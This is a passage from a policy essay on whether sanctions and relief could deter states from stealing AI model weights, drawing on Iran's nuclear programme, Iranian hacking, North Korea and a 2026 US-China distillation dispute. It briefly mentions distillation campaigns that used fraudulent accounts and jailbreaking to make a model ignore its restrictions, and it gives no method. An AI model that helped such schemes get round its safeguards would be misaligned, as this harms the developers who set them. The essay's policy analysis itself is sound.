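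Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to break them one at a time. By November 2020 it had twelve times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. Supporters of maximum pressure reply that the worst steps came later, when Iran expected or faced a less strict American president. Iran started enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, and its oil sales to China recovered over the next few years. This is a reasonable objection to blaming sanctions for everything that followed, but two and a half years of maximum pressure had produced no new concession. Both enrichment steps also followed attacks on the programme. The first came after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist, and the second after an explosion at Natanz.

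The US withdrawal also made any later deal harder to reach. In the example above, if Iran now thinks relief has only a 40% chance of lasting, the expected value of that relief falls from $160 billion to $80 billion. Iran would then refuse the same deal it had accepted at 80%, even if the sanctions were as painful as before.

The loss of the deal also gradually reduced what inspectors could see. In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and could never fully reconstruct the record.

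The 2015 nuclear deal included a rule, known as snapback, in case Iran cheated. If a member of the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. China, which bought most of Iran's oil, joined Russia in rejecting their return. An AI coalition could copy this rule for suspended sanctions, but the rule would not make states enforce them.

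### War, blockade and the programme in December 2026

By then, Israel had already bombed the programme from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States had struck three nuclear sites on June 22. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. They did more damage to Iran's enrichment capacity than two decades of sanctions had.

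According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* explains that this could in theory make about ten bombs. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA the next month and has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, so the IAEA cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has now, where it is, or whether enrichment has stopped. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the 60% enriched uranium.

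Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, starting a wider war. A ceasefire followed on April 8, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports that month. Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran agreed on June 18 to negotiate over the nuclear programme and the lifting of sanctions within 60 days. They missed the August 17 deadline. A week later the US Treasury began Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign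 to cut Iran off from its remaining trade and banking links.

Sanctions are now doing extreme economic harm to Iran. Newsroom America's *Treasury Marks 100 Days of Iran Sanctions Campaign* (2026) reports the Treasury's claim that Iran has loaded no oil for export since August 25. In mid-November, analysts at the shipping data company Kpler warned that Iran's crude export income could disappear by mid-December (Scott, 2026, *Mid-December Deadline Looms As Iran's Crude Export Income Faces Complete Collapse*). Their warning implies that Iran was still receiving some money, presumably from oil already at sea.

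The effect of the sanctions is hard to separate from that of the war. A dollar bought 1.65 million rials just before the war and 2.02 million on August 24, according to Axios' *5 ways Iran's economy is wilting under Trump's pressure* (2026). By November 28 it bought about 2.99 million, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Rial Falls to Near 3 Million to US Dollar* (2026). The rial thus lost 18% of its dollar value in the first six months and another 32% in the next three, so the new sanctions may well have hurt. But EconoTimes' *Iranian Rial Trades Near 3 Million Per Dollar Amid U.S. Sanctions* (2026) reports that consumer prices were already 87.9% higher than a year earlier in July, before the operation began, and 88.7% higher in October, so the war had evidently caused most of that inflation. Export figures do not separate the two effects either, because they do not distinguish tankers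 that stay away for fear of Treasury sanctions from those the US Navy turns back.

So far the sanctions have not produced a deal. In November, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that talks had stalled over the enriched uranium stockpile. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran's security chief insisted the uranium would stay in the country. The foreign ministry also ruled out suspending or reducing enrichment, according to *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. On December 7, the head of Iran's atomic agency said that the supreme leader had not authorised nuclear talks with the United States and that no IAEA inspectors were in the country.

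Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has promised to continue sanctions until Iran "understands that it will never be allowed to obtain a nuclear weapon" (Shalal, 2026, *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*). By Nephew's standards this is a poor condition for ending sanctions, because it does not tell Iran which steps would bring relief. Negotiators may have given more precise terms in private.

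Nobody can now credit a change in the programme to sanctions alone. The White House's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) says the military had "crippled" the programme before the new campaign started. If Iran gives up its uranium in 2027, it may do so to sell oil, to end the blockade or to avoid a third round of bombing. If it refuses, that will not prove that sanctions could never have worked, because two attacks during a dispute over its nuclear programme have given the government a much stronger reason to want a bomb.

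### The Mabna Institute

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* describes how Mabna, a company in Tehran, stole academic research. From about 2013, Mabna's hackers targeted more than 100,000 professors with emails meant to capture their passwords. They got into about 8,000 accounts at more than 300 universities and copied 31.5 terabytes of journals, theses, books and other data to servers abroad. That is over fifteen times the size of a model with one trillion weights stored at two bytes each.

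Prosecutors say Mabna ran the university campaign for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Two websites also sold customers in Iran the stolen material or access to the professors' accounts. Like stolen model weights, the research was useful as soon as it arrived, and the universities still had their copies.

On March 23, 2018, the United States charged nine people connected with Mabna and imposed sanctions on them and the company. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the case would disrupt the hackers' operations and "deter similar crimes", but there is little sign that it did. *Silent Librarian University Attacks Continue Unabated in Days Following Indictment*, by the security company PhishLabs, counted 18 new attacks on 14 universities within two weeks of the charges. PhishLabs had linked more than 780 attacks to the group over four and a half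 years, an average of six or seven every two weeks, although it may have missed many of the early ones.

The attacks were still going on in the summer of 2019, when the group set up at least 20 new web addresses to target more than 60 universities, according to *COBALT DICKENS Goes Back to School Again* by Secureworks, another security company. The group was also still using some addresses from before the charges. Secureworks found that the hackers had not changed their operations in response to law enforcement or publicity. It recommended multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Some universities had adopted it specifically because of this group. Multi-factor authentication is a form of denial, because it makes a stolen password much less useful, which the sanctions did not do.

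Both companies identified the group by its methods, so some of the later attacks may have been by imitators. The evidence about one sanctioned hacker, Behzad Mesri, is more direct. The Treasury also sanctioned him on the same day in March 2018, over the hacking and attempted extortion of HBO, an American television company, and again in 2019. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, since at least the summer of 2023 Mesri has jointly led a group of hackers who often work for Iran's intelligence ministry. Its members have stolen data from American defence contractors, energy companies and banks.

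In August 2026 prosecutors brought new charges against 17 people they described as members of Mabna, including Mesri and the original nine (U.S. Department of Justice, *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, 2026). Six days later the Treasury sanctioned four of them, along with another member of Mesri's group.

Other Iranian hackers remained active. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation* describes charges that a Revolutionary Guard group stole material to influence the 2024 American presidential election. There is no reliable count of all Iranian hacking before and after 2018, so we can't rule out that sanctions prevented some attacks. But the people sanctioned had little to lose, because American law already barred most business with Iran and a hacker who stays there can avoid arrest.

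Sanctions relief did not stop the hacking either. *Iran's Cyber Capabilities Expanded throughout Nuclear Talks* (2018), from FDD, a Washington think tank critical of the nuclear deal, points out that Mabna's campaign ran from 2013 to 2017. It continued through the harshest sanctions, the negotiations and nearly two years of relief. The deal did not cover hacking, so Iran could steal research without violating it. A coalition that wants a state to stop stealing models would have to make that an explicit condition of any relief.

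### From uranium to model weights

Iran's record supports asking a state that has stolen a model for partial concessions. Iran gave up about two-thirds of its centrifuges in return for sanctions relief, but it would not give up enrichment. Tarvia might likewise accept inspected limits on its chips while refusing to delete its model. Members would also have to honour the deal, or Tarvia would expect any later relief to be as short-lived as Iran's.

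The timing is much less encouraging, because Europe's oil embargo came six years after the Security Council's first demand in 2006, and the deal took another three. Governments had that long since enrichment is slow and happens at large sites that satellites and inspectors could watch. Tarvia could use a stolen model at once, and for years before similar sanctions reached full strength. Miller's finding that sanctions rarely stop a nuclear programme once it has begun should therefore apply even more strongly to stolen weights.

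Iran's missing 60% enriched uranium is a better comparison for a stolen model than its centrifuges are. Other governments know that Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of it in June 2025, but they do not know where it is now, even though the plants that made it have been bombed. Their problem is still easier than an AI coalition's would be, because Iran cannot copy the uranium, so anyone who found and removed the containers would leave no copies behind.

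## What can still be threatened against a heavily sanctioned state

Another round of sanctions would probably not stop a government like North Korea's from stealing a model, because it would add little to the losses from existing sanctions. To deter the theft, a coalition has to threaten something the state still has, or give it something new that it would lose by stealing.

### Adding relief to the calculation

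Suppose Tarvia is already under heavy sanctions over its weapons programmes. It expects to gain $2 billion from a stolen model and puts its chance of punishment at 40%. Members have already banned so much that new sanctions could cost it only another $0.5 billion. The expected loss is $0.2 billion, a tenth of the gain. Getting better at identifying the thief would not make the theft unprofitable, because even certain punishment would cost Tarvia only a quarter of what it gained.

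The coalition could instead promise to lift some of the existing sanctions as long as Tarvia steals nothing. A theft that came to light would then cost Tarvia the relief as well. With V for the value of the relief and c for the chance that it will really arrive, the condition becomes

p × (L + c × V) > G.

If the relief is worth $10 billion and Tarvia thinks it is 50% likely to arrive, Tarvia has $5.5 billion at stake. The expected loss is 40% of that, or $2.2 billion, which is just enough to deter. If Tarvia thinks the relief is only 30% likely, the expected loss falls to $1.4 billion and deterrence fails again. The threat deters only if Tarvia thinks the relief is more than 45% likely.

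Sanctions relief cannot make up for poor detection. If the chance of punishment were 10% and Tarvia thought relief was 50% likely, the relief would have to be worth more than $39 billion, which is implausible for a small coal exporter.

### What such a state still has to lose

The response to the Binance theft suggests that few new penalties remain for North Korea. A State Department spokesperson urged governments to enforce existing sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026). South Korea was considering its own cyber sanctions.

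Governments can still threaten foreign banks that handle the state's money. In September 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. The Treasury used Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets it bar American banks from holding accounts for a foreign bank. Without such accounts, a bank struggles to make payments in dollars. Customers withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days, and Macau's authorities froze about $25 million linked to North Korea. The sum was small, but banks elsewhere began closing North Korean accounts for fear of the same treatment.

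Freezing the $25 million hurt North Korea but did not restrain it. The government boycotted nuclear talks over the money and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006. Returning the money had more influence. North Korea wanted it back badly enough to bargain, and it shut down its plutonium reactor in July 2007, a month after receiving the money. It restarted the reactor in 2013.

Later bank cases brought no comparable bargain. In November 2017 the U.S. Treasury cut off Bank of Dandong, a Chinese bank it called a conduit for illicit North Korean finance, from the U.S. financial system (*FinCEN Further Restricts North Korea's Access to the U.S. Financial System*). FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, used the same power in 2025 against Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that laundered the proceeds of North Korean thefts and online scams (*Imposition of Special Measure Regarding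 Huione Group*). AML Intelligence (2025) reported that, according to American officials, Huione had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. FinCEN later proposed extending the ban to H-Pay Service and any other successor, because Huione had tried to get around it. A broker that can reopen under another name has less to lose from such a ban than a bank with a licence and depositors.

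North Korea also earns a modest income from workers overseas. On October 28, 2026, the Treasury sanctioned ten people and one organisation over North Korean IT workers (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*). Some of the workers were in Russia, according to *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (The Korea Times, 2026). Russia shows no sign of wanting to send its North Korean workers home, and even if it sent them all, North Korea would lose at most about $225 million a year.

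Restricting fuel would be a much stronger threat. UN rules still let North Korea import four million barrels of crude oil a year, most of it from China. In its last major resolution on North Korea, in December 2017, the Security Council threatened to restrict the country's oil further if it tested another intercontinental missile. North Korea tested one in March 2022. That May the United States proposed cutting the crude limit to three million barrels and freezing the Lazarus Group's assets. China and Russia vetoed the proposal, although both had voted for the 2017 resolution.

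Heavily sanctioned states often still have a lot to lose, but a patron outside the coalition controls it. China was the only major customer for Iranian oil even when the United States briefly permitted sales in June 2026 (Gnana, 2026, *US waiver throws Iran oil exports a lifeline after five-year low*). The figure of $0.5 billion for Tarvia assumes that its two neighbours would keep buying its coal after a theft. If they instead promised to respond to a theft by stopping purchases worth $1 billion a year for five years, Tarvia would have $5.5 billion at stake. Their promise would deter Tarvia as effectively as the offer of relief did, without anyone having to trust the coalition to lift sanctions.

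Sanctions can also target the private wealth of leaders. *On Target?* (Draca, Garred and colleagues, 2022) studied companies on Tehran's stock exchange that belonged to the Revolutionary Guard or to Setad, a conglomerate under the supreme leader. In November 2013 a breakthrough in the nuclear talks raised returns on these shares by 3.8 percentage points over two days, adding about $465 million to the two groups' holdings. Other companies' shares rose too, but by less. Sanctions relief therefore offered Iran's leaders a personal gain, though the study cannot show that this influenced their decision.

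A simple model in the same paper shows why such targeting is appealing. As in the earlier examples, only a loss of more than $5 billion would deter Tarvia's government. If its leaders value their own money four times as highly as everyone else's, taking $1.25 billion from them alone would have the same effect. But if they bear only a tenth of the loss and the public bears the rest, the total loss has to be about $3.8 billion. Leaders who expect sanctions can hide their money or keep it at home, so Tarvia's leaders may have little that sanctions can reach.

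Recovering what a thief has taken reduces the gain, G, instead of adding to the loss. *US cracks down on North Korean cryptocurrency-theft scheme, recovers more Binance funds* (Geller, 2026) describes American agents using court orders to recover stolen funds in November 2026. This approach is promising for stolen money, even when the thief has nothing left to lose, but it would not work for copied weights.

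### Why promises of relief are hard to believe

Sanctions relief gives a coalition leverage only if the target believes that its behaviour will determine whether it gets relief and keeps it. Relief can be brief. On June 22, 2026, the United States issued a 60-day waiver of its oil sanctions on Iran, according to Gulf Times' *After first talks US waives oil sanctions against Iran* (2026). It revoked the waiver on July 7, after Iran attacked three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz (CBS News' *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers*).

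The waiver had given Iran something to lose, but the attacks happened anyway. This is only weak evidence against relief in general, because the two countries had recently been at war and 60 days of oil sales are worth far less than a lasting settlement. But Iran also had reason to doubt that a lasting settlement would bring economic relief. *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (Arab News, 2026) reported that the relief would depend partly on a deeply divided Security Council.

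American law can make relief difficult even for a president who wants to grant it. A 2016 law on North Korea lets the president suspend the sanctions it requires for up to a year, but only after certifying progress on several matters, including counterfeiting, money laundering, abducted foreigners and conditions in prison camps. Ending the sanctions also requires significant progress towards dismantling the country's weapons programmes and opening its political system. A president who promised to lift them in return for North Korea leaving AI companies alone would need Congress to change the law.

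Later governments can also take relief away, as the American withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018 showed, and sometimes the government that granted the relief does so itself. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) describes an agreement in August 2023 to release $6 billion of Iranian oil money in return for five American detainees. Iran freed the detainees in September, as agreed, and the money moved to Qatar. In October, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States had Qatar freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it.

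Pauly calls the underlying problem entanglement. A government ties several demands to the same punishment, so a target that meets one demand still suffers for the others. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa refused to sign the nuclear non-proliferation treaty partly because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if it signed. In the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly suggests that North Korea similarly suspects the United States would relabel its nuclear sanctions as sanctions over missiles or human rights.

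Private banks can hold back relief as well. *The shadow of sanctions* finds that after Iran, North Korea and Libya were granted relief, financial companies' willingness to resume business depended on whether the target was still on a US Treasury blacklist. Returning the $25 million held at Banco Delta Asia took months because banks were afraid to handle it, even with American approval. The money finally moved through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank.

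The opposite problem arises when sanctioning states grant relief whatever the target does. GIGA, a German research institute, notes that fewer than half of imposed sanctions end with any compliance by the target. The European Union, for example, resumed development aid to Sudan despite the regime's continuing human rights violations. If Tarvia expects members to tire of their sanctions and lift them anyway, it will not fear losing relief by stealing a model, and V in the condition shrinks.

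### When governments do believe them

Pauly examined 21 attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes with threats of sanctions or force, and counted concessions in 15. That is surprisingly high, since other researchers estimate that American threats in general succeed between 18% and 31% of the time. The result depends on a generous definition of concessions, which includes partial and temporary ones such as cancelling a purchase or admitting inspectors. Many of the threats also involved force, so the figure is weak evidence about sanctions alone.

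Pauly argues that the steps governments take to make a threat more believable can make the target doubt their promise of restraint if it complies. A large coalition, for example, can do more harm to a target but has more members who might refuse to stop. In the cases Pauly studied, it helped when the governments making the threat separated one demand from the others, kept control of allies and legislators who wanted to go on punishing the target, and showed the target what they already knew.

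Iran's 2015 deal had all three. The Obama administration separated nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, a new law limited Congress's power to block relief, and Israel held off from attacking. Inspectors already knew a lot about Iran's past weapons work, so Iran's concessions would reveal less that others could use against Iran.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) similarly concludes that belief in such promises depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. Its survey experiments found that a record of breaking past bargains can make new promises less convincing. Pauly does not think a bad record rules out agreement, since Iran accepted the 2015 nuclear deal despite what had happened to Libya.

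Evidence from the International Criminal Court points the same way. Andrew Miller, whom Pauly cites, found that after the court indicted people, the armed groups linked to them at first attacked civilians much less. When the court did not lift the indictments, the attacks returned to their earlier level. The groups seem to have held back while they thought doing so might get the indictments lifted.

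An AI coalition could therefore allow Tarvia a fixed amount of coal exports and bank payments on the single condition that it does not steal models, while keeping members' nuclear sanctions separate. Granting the relief in instalments would let Tarvia see it arrive and give the country more to lose each year.

Suppose the $10 billion of relief comes as $2 billion a year for five years, and each year politics might end the programme for good. If Tarvia puts that chance at 20% a year, starting with the first payment, the payments have an expected value of about $5.4 billion. Added to the $0.5 billion Tarvia already stands to lose, that is enough to deter it from stealing the model. At 40% a year, the payments are worth only about $2.8 billion, and Tarvia steals the model. The arrangement works only if Tarvia thinks the yearly risk is about 25% or less, a limit that countries that hold elections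 would find hard to meet.

*The Complex Road to Undoing Sanctions Regimes* (2025), from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, lists reversibility and credibility among the trade-offs that governments face. If members can cancel relief overnight, their threat to do so is effective, but Tarvia has little reason to trust that the relief will last. A reasonable compromise would be to continue relief automatically unless an agreed majority finds that Tarvia has stolen a model. Pauly also recommends putting expiry dates on sanctions, since letting a measure lapse is politically easier than voting to reward an enemy.

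A serious objection to offering Tarvia sanctions relief is that the coalition would be rewarding it for not committing a crime. The members would also have less to offer in talks about nuclear weapons, though this matters less if those talks are stalled. Other poor states might train hackers in the hope of a similar offer. That is harder to avoid, but the coalition could limit it by offering relief only to states already under sanctions for other reasons.

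### Holding some penalties back

If Tarvia steals a model anyway, the coalition has to decide how much of its remaining pressure to use. Using all of it would leave nothing to threaten if Tarvia did something worse. Pauly compares this to criminal punishment, where the penalty for a second murder adds almost nothing to the penalty for the first. If robbers were executed like murderers, they would have less reason to leave their victims alive.

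Even a small reserve may be useful against acts that bring Tarvia less than the theft itself. The gains and chances below are invented.

| Act | Gain to Tarvia | Chance of punishment | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the model | $2 billion | 40% | More than $5 billion |
| Selling one copy to a criminal group | $100 million | 40% | More than $250 million |
| Attacking a power company for ransom | $200 million | 60% | More than $333 million |

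Threatening the $0.5 billion that Tarvia has left cannot deter the theft. It could deter either the sale or the attack if the coalition had not already imposed that loss. It could not deter both, because separate penalties for them would have to total more than $583 million. It also could not deter repeated sales of copies. Ten sales at the same price would bring in $1 billion, and deterring them would require threatening a loss of more than $2.5 billion.

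Critics can object that restraint rewards the original offence and may encourage other states to commit it. In 1975, after Cambodia had seized an American ship, Henry Kissinger wanted to bomb Cambodia even once the crew were free, arguing that "we should not give the impression that we will stop." A trading state that would gain $2 billion from theft and lose $6 billion if punished is deterred by a 40% chance of punishment, because its expected loss is $2.4 billion. If Tarvia's light treatment persuades that state that the real chance is 30%, its expected loss drops to $1.8 billion and it has reason to steal.

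The coalition can reduce this danger by deciding and explaining the penalties before any theft. It could punish trading states heavily and at once, since they have enough to lose for the threat to work, but impose penalties on isolated states only if they sell the model or use it in an attack. This is less fair, because two states would receive different punishments for the same theft. It still seems better than using up the remaining pressure on Tarvia on penalties that would not have deterred the theft and cannot undo it.

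A suspended penalty works only if members are still willing to impose it later. The Security Council's threat to restrict North Korea's oil had a clear trigger but needed a new vote, and by 2022 two members that had backed the threat no longer supported it. An automatic penalty, like the snapback rule in the Iran deal, would avoid that vote. However, national laws that make sanctions mandatory, such as the BLADE Act, can make penalties harder to keep in reserve.

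### Deterring resale and attacks after a theft

Resale should be easier to deter than theft because it needs a buyer, who may have foreign bank accounts or customers to lose even if Tarvia has none. The American sanctions on Operation Zero showed that a government will punish a buyer. A sale also creates messages and payments that intelligence agencies may intercept. Tarvia also has reasons to be cautious, because each copy it sells makes the model less exclusive, and the buyer could resell the model or use it against Tarvia.

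The closest nuclear precedent is discouraging. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, President George W. Bush warned that the United States would hold it "fully accountable" if it transferred nuclear weapons or material. At the time, North Korea was helping Syria build a reactor suited to making plutonium. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007, and the United States disclosed North Korea's role in April 2008. Six months later, the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism to keep nuclear talks going.

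Bush's warning mentioned weapons and material, so it may not have applied to a reactor without fuel, and the project had begun years before the warning. Even so, North Korea received no major new penalty for its part in the project. A warning about stolen models would need to explicitly cover partial transfers, such as letting a criminal group use the model through Tarvia's computers or giving the group a smaller model distilled from the original.

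A state with almost no trade left still has power stations, military networks and leaders who want to stay alive, so the members could threaten cyber or military retaliation after running out of economic penalties. That threat carries a risk of war, but it is more believable as a response to a deadly attack than to the copying of a file. Attacks are easier to notice than theft or resale because someone suffers the damage. They are also more likely to bring a response, since most governments accept spying as normal but not the destruction of a power grid. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could lead it to invoke its collective defence clause.

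To deter these later acts, the coalition may have to tell Tarvia privately that it knows about the theft. Pauly describes how American and British officials showed Libya some of what they had learned about its secret nuclear purchases, which helped persuade Libya that confessing would reveal little more. Coalition members could similarly tell Tarvia what they know, which acts would bring the suspended penalties, and what would bring relief. But doing so might expose a spy or a compromised network, which would make the next theft harder to detect.

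Such a warning would do little to deter quiet uses. Tarvia's army could use the model for years to read intercepted messages or design weapons without giving the coalition an event to punish.

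## Whether governments would sanction China, and who would join them

China has much more to lose from sanctions than North Korea, which has little left. It exported about $3.8 trillion of goods in 2025, and its companies need foreign customers, investors and technology. The loss that sanctions could cause, L in the condition for deterrence, is therefore very large. The term that weakens deterrence is s, the chance that other governments would impose sanctions, because China can seriously harm their economies in return.

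A dispute over distillation in 2026 tested whether governments would sanction China. American officials called distillation theft and threatened sanctions over it, though it is a milder offence than stealing a model's weights.

### Threats over distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, according to Defense One (2026). The White House responded on April 23 with a memorandum to the heads of federal departments. The memorandum described campaigns that used proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions), according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*.

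The memorandum named no companies. It promised to share information with American developers and to explore ways of holding the distillers accountable. Just Security notes that the next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the three companies, and that it sent Beijing a formal message. None of these steps penalized the companies. In *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, O'Brien cited an analyst who thought President Trump might not want to upset President Xi before a state visit to Beijing in May.

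The threat became explicit in July, after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of foreign developers that copy American models, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft" (SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026)).

Some of the strongest objections came from American companies. Nearly 200 of them, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked the administration not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. They warned that a ban would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, as The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reported. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter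 from large American firms defending open-weight models in general.

Sanctions on a developer could have some of the same effects as a ban on its models. Just Security explains that freezing a Chinese laboratory's property would disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise hard legal questions for American firms that had built products on its models. Senator Cotton's office cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That looks too high, because in 2025 the investor Martin Casado gave a similar figure only for the minority of start-ups that used open-weight models.

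### What the accused companies had lost by December

By mid-October the United States had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). By early December there was no public sign that this had changed, or that the Treasury had frozen the property of any of the six companies American agencies accused in September. One of the six, Z.AI, had been on the Entity List since January 2025, but for allegedly helping China's military. The October sanctions over Linwei Ding's theft from Google applied to other companies.

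Fear of a quarrel with Beijing probably contributed to this restraint. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a committee of officials approved Entity List restrictions on DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025. The administration then held off because it was wary of escalating tensions. The committee acted over national security risks, not distillation, but the same caution would apply to both. In November Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, the cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026).

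The timing of the year's summits also fits this explanation. In July Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Reuters that Chinese retaliation for sanctions could wreck both a planned dialogue on AI and the presidents' meeting on September 24 (*As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts*, 2026). The sanctions did not come, and the meeting went ahead. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that it launched the dialogue. The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

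But no official has publicly said that the talks were the reason. The start-ups' objections or the lack of a law written for distillation could also explain the delay. The talks also did not stop every measure. The administration issued its rule on remote access to chips on November 16, the day Trump left for Asia, and the rule took effect on November 19, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm, hour-long meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved.

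The accused companies did suffer, though not from sanctions for distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the companies who said Z.AI had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and says it performs as well as models three or four times its size. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad.

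The chip rule and the blocking of fraudulent accounts are both forms of denial. The chip rule does little to deter distillation, because it applies equally to Chinese companies that have never distilled an American model. It raises q, the chance that a company suffers the penalty even if it does not distill. Blocking fraudulent accounts would not hinder a thief who had the weights, because the thief would no longer need the developer's service.

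Z.AI's record also raises doubts about the Entity List. In the nearly two years after it was listed, the company built GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Anthropic's researchers found could carry out complete cyberattacks. The new rule could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027, which suggests that Z.AI had been using American chips abroad despite its listing.

Governments might respond more harshly to the theft of weights than to distillation, because the offence is clearer and the loss is greater. But they would probably have less evidence, which would make it easier for an administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel to do nothing.

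### China's side of the argument

China's Commerce Ministry calls the American position "AI hegemony". In July it said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that some Chinese models had appeared at about the same time as the leading American ones, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). In September it called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use to learn from one another, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. They add that the American advisory itself accepted distillation as a legitimate research method.

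The ministry is right about the technique, but whether a particular use is fair depends on permission. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that expressly allows others to distil it, so an American company that does so has DeepSeek's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their models' answers, and someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names to do so presumably knows it is forbidden.

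China's charge of double standards is stronger on training data. American developers trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The government of Brazil or Indonesia could reasonably see the distillation dispute as a quarrel between two groups of companies that both take other people's work without permission, and decline to join American sanctions.

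That defence would not work for stolen weights. No government claims that breaking into a company and copying its model is normal industry practice, so China would have to deny the theft instead of defending it.

### How China can retaliate

China has created three sanctions lists since 2020. The table draws on WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire*.

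| List | What China can do to those on it | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Freeze assets in China, ban travel and forbid business | 39 |
| Unreliable Entities List | Ban trade with China or investment in it, and impose fines | 76 |
| Export control list | Block supplies of goods with both civilian and military uses | 82 |

WilmerHale considers the effect of the first list largely symbolic. China has mostly used it against defence companies that sell weapons to Taiwan and do little business in China, while sparing parent companies whose civilian products it needs. Penalties on OpenAI or Anthropic would also be largely symbolic, because neither offers its models in China. Beijing would have to punish companies outside the dispute, such as Apple or Tesla, to do serious harm.

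China has shown it will respond quickly to American measures. On June 22, 2026, it imposed export controls on ten American firms in response to a Pentagon blacklist (Kok, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*, 2026). On August 5, after new American trade restrictions, it tightened controls on exports of drone parts to the United States and opened an investigation into imported office printers (Global Times, *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures*, 2026). It has also considered limiting foreigners' access to Chinese AI models, according to Reuters, though it could not recall weights people have already downloaded.

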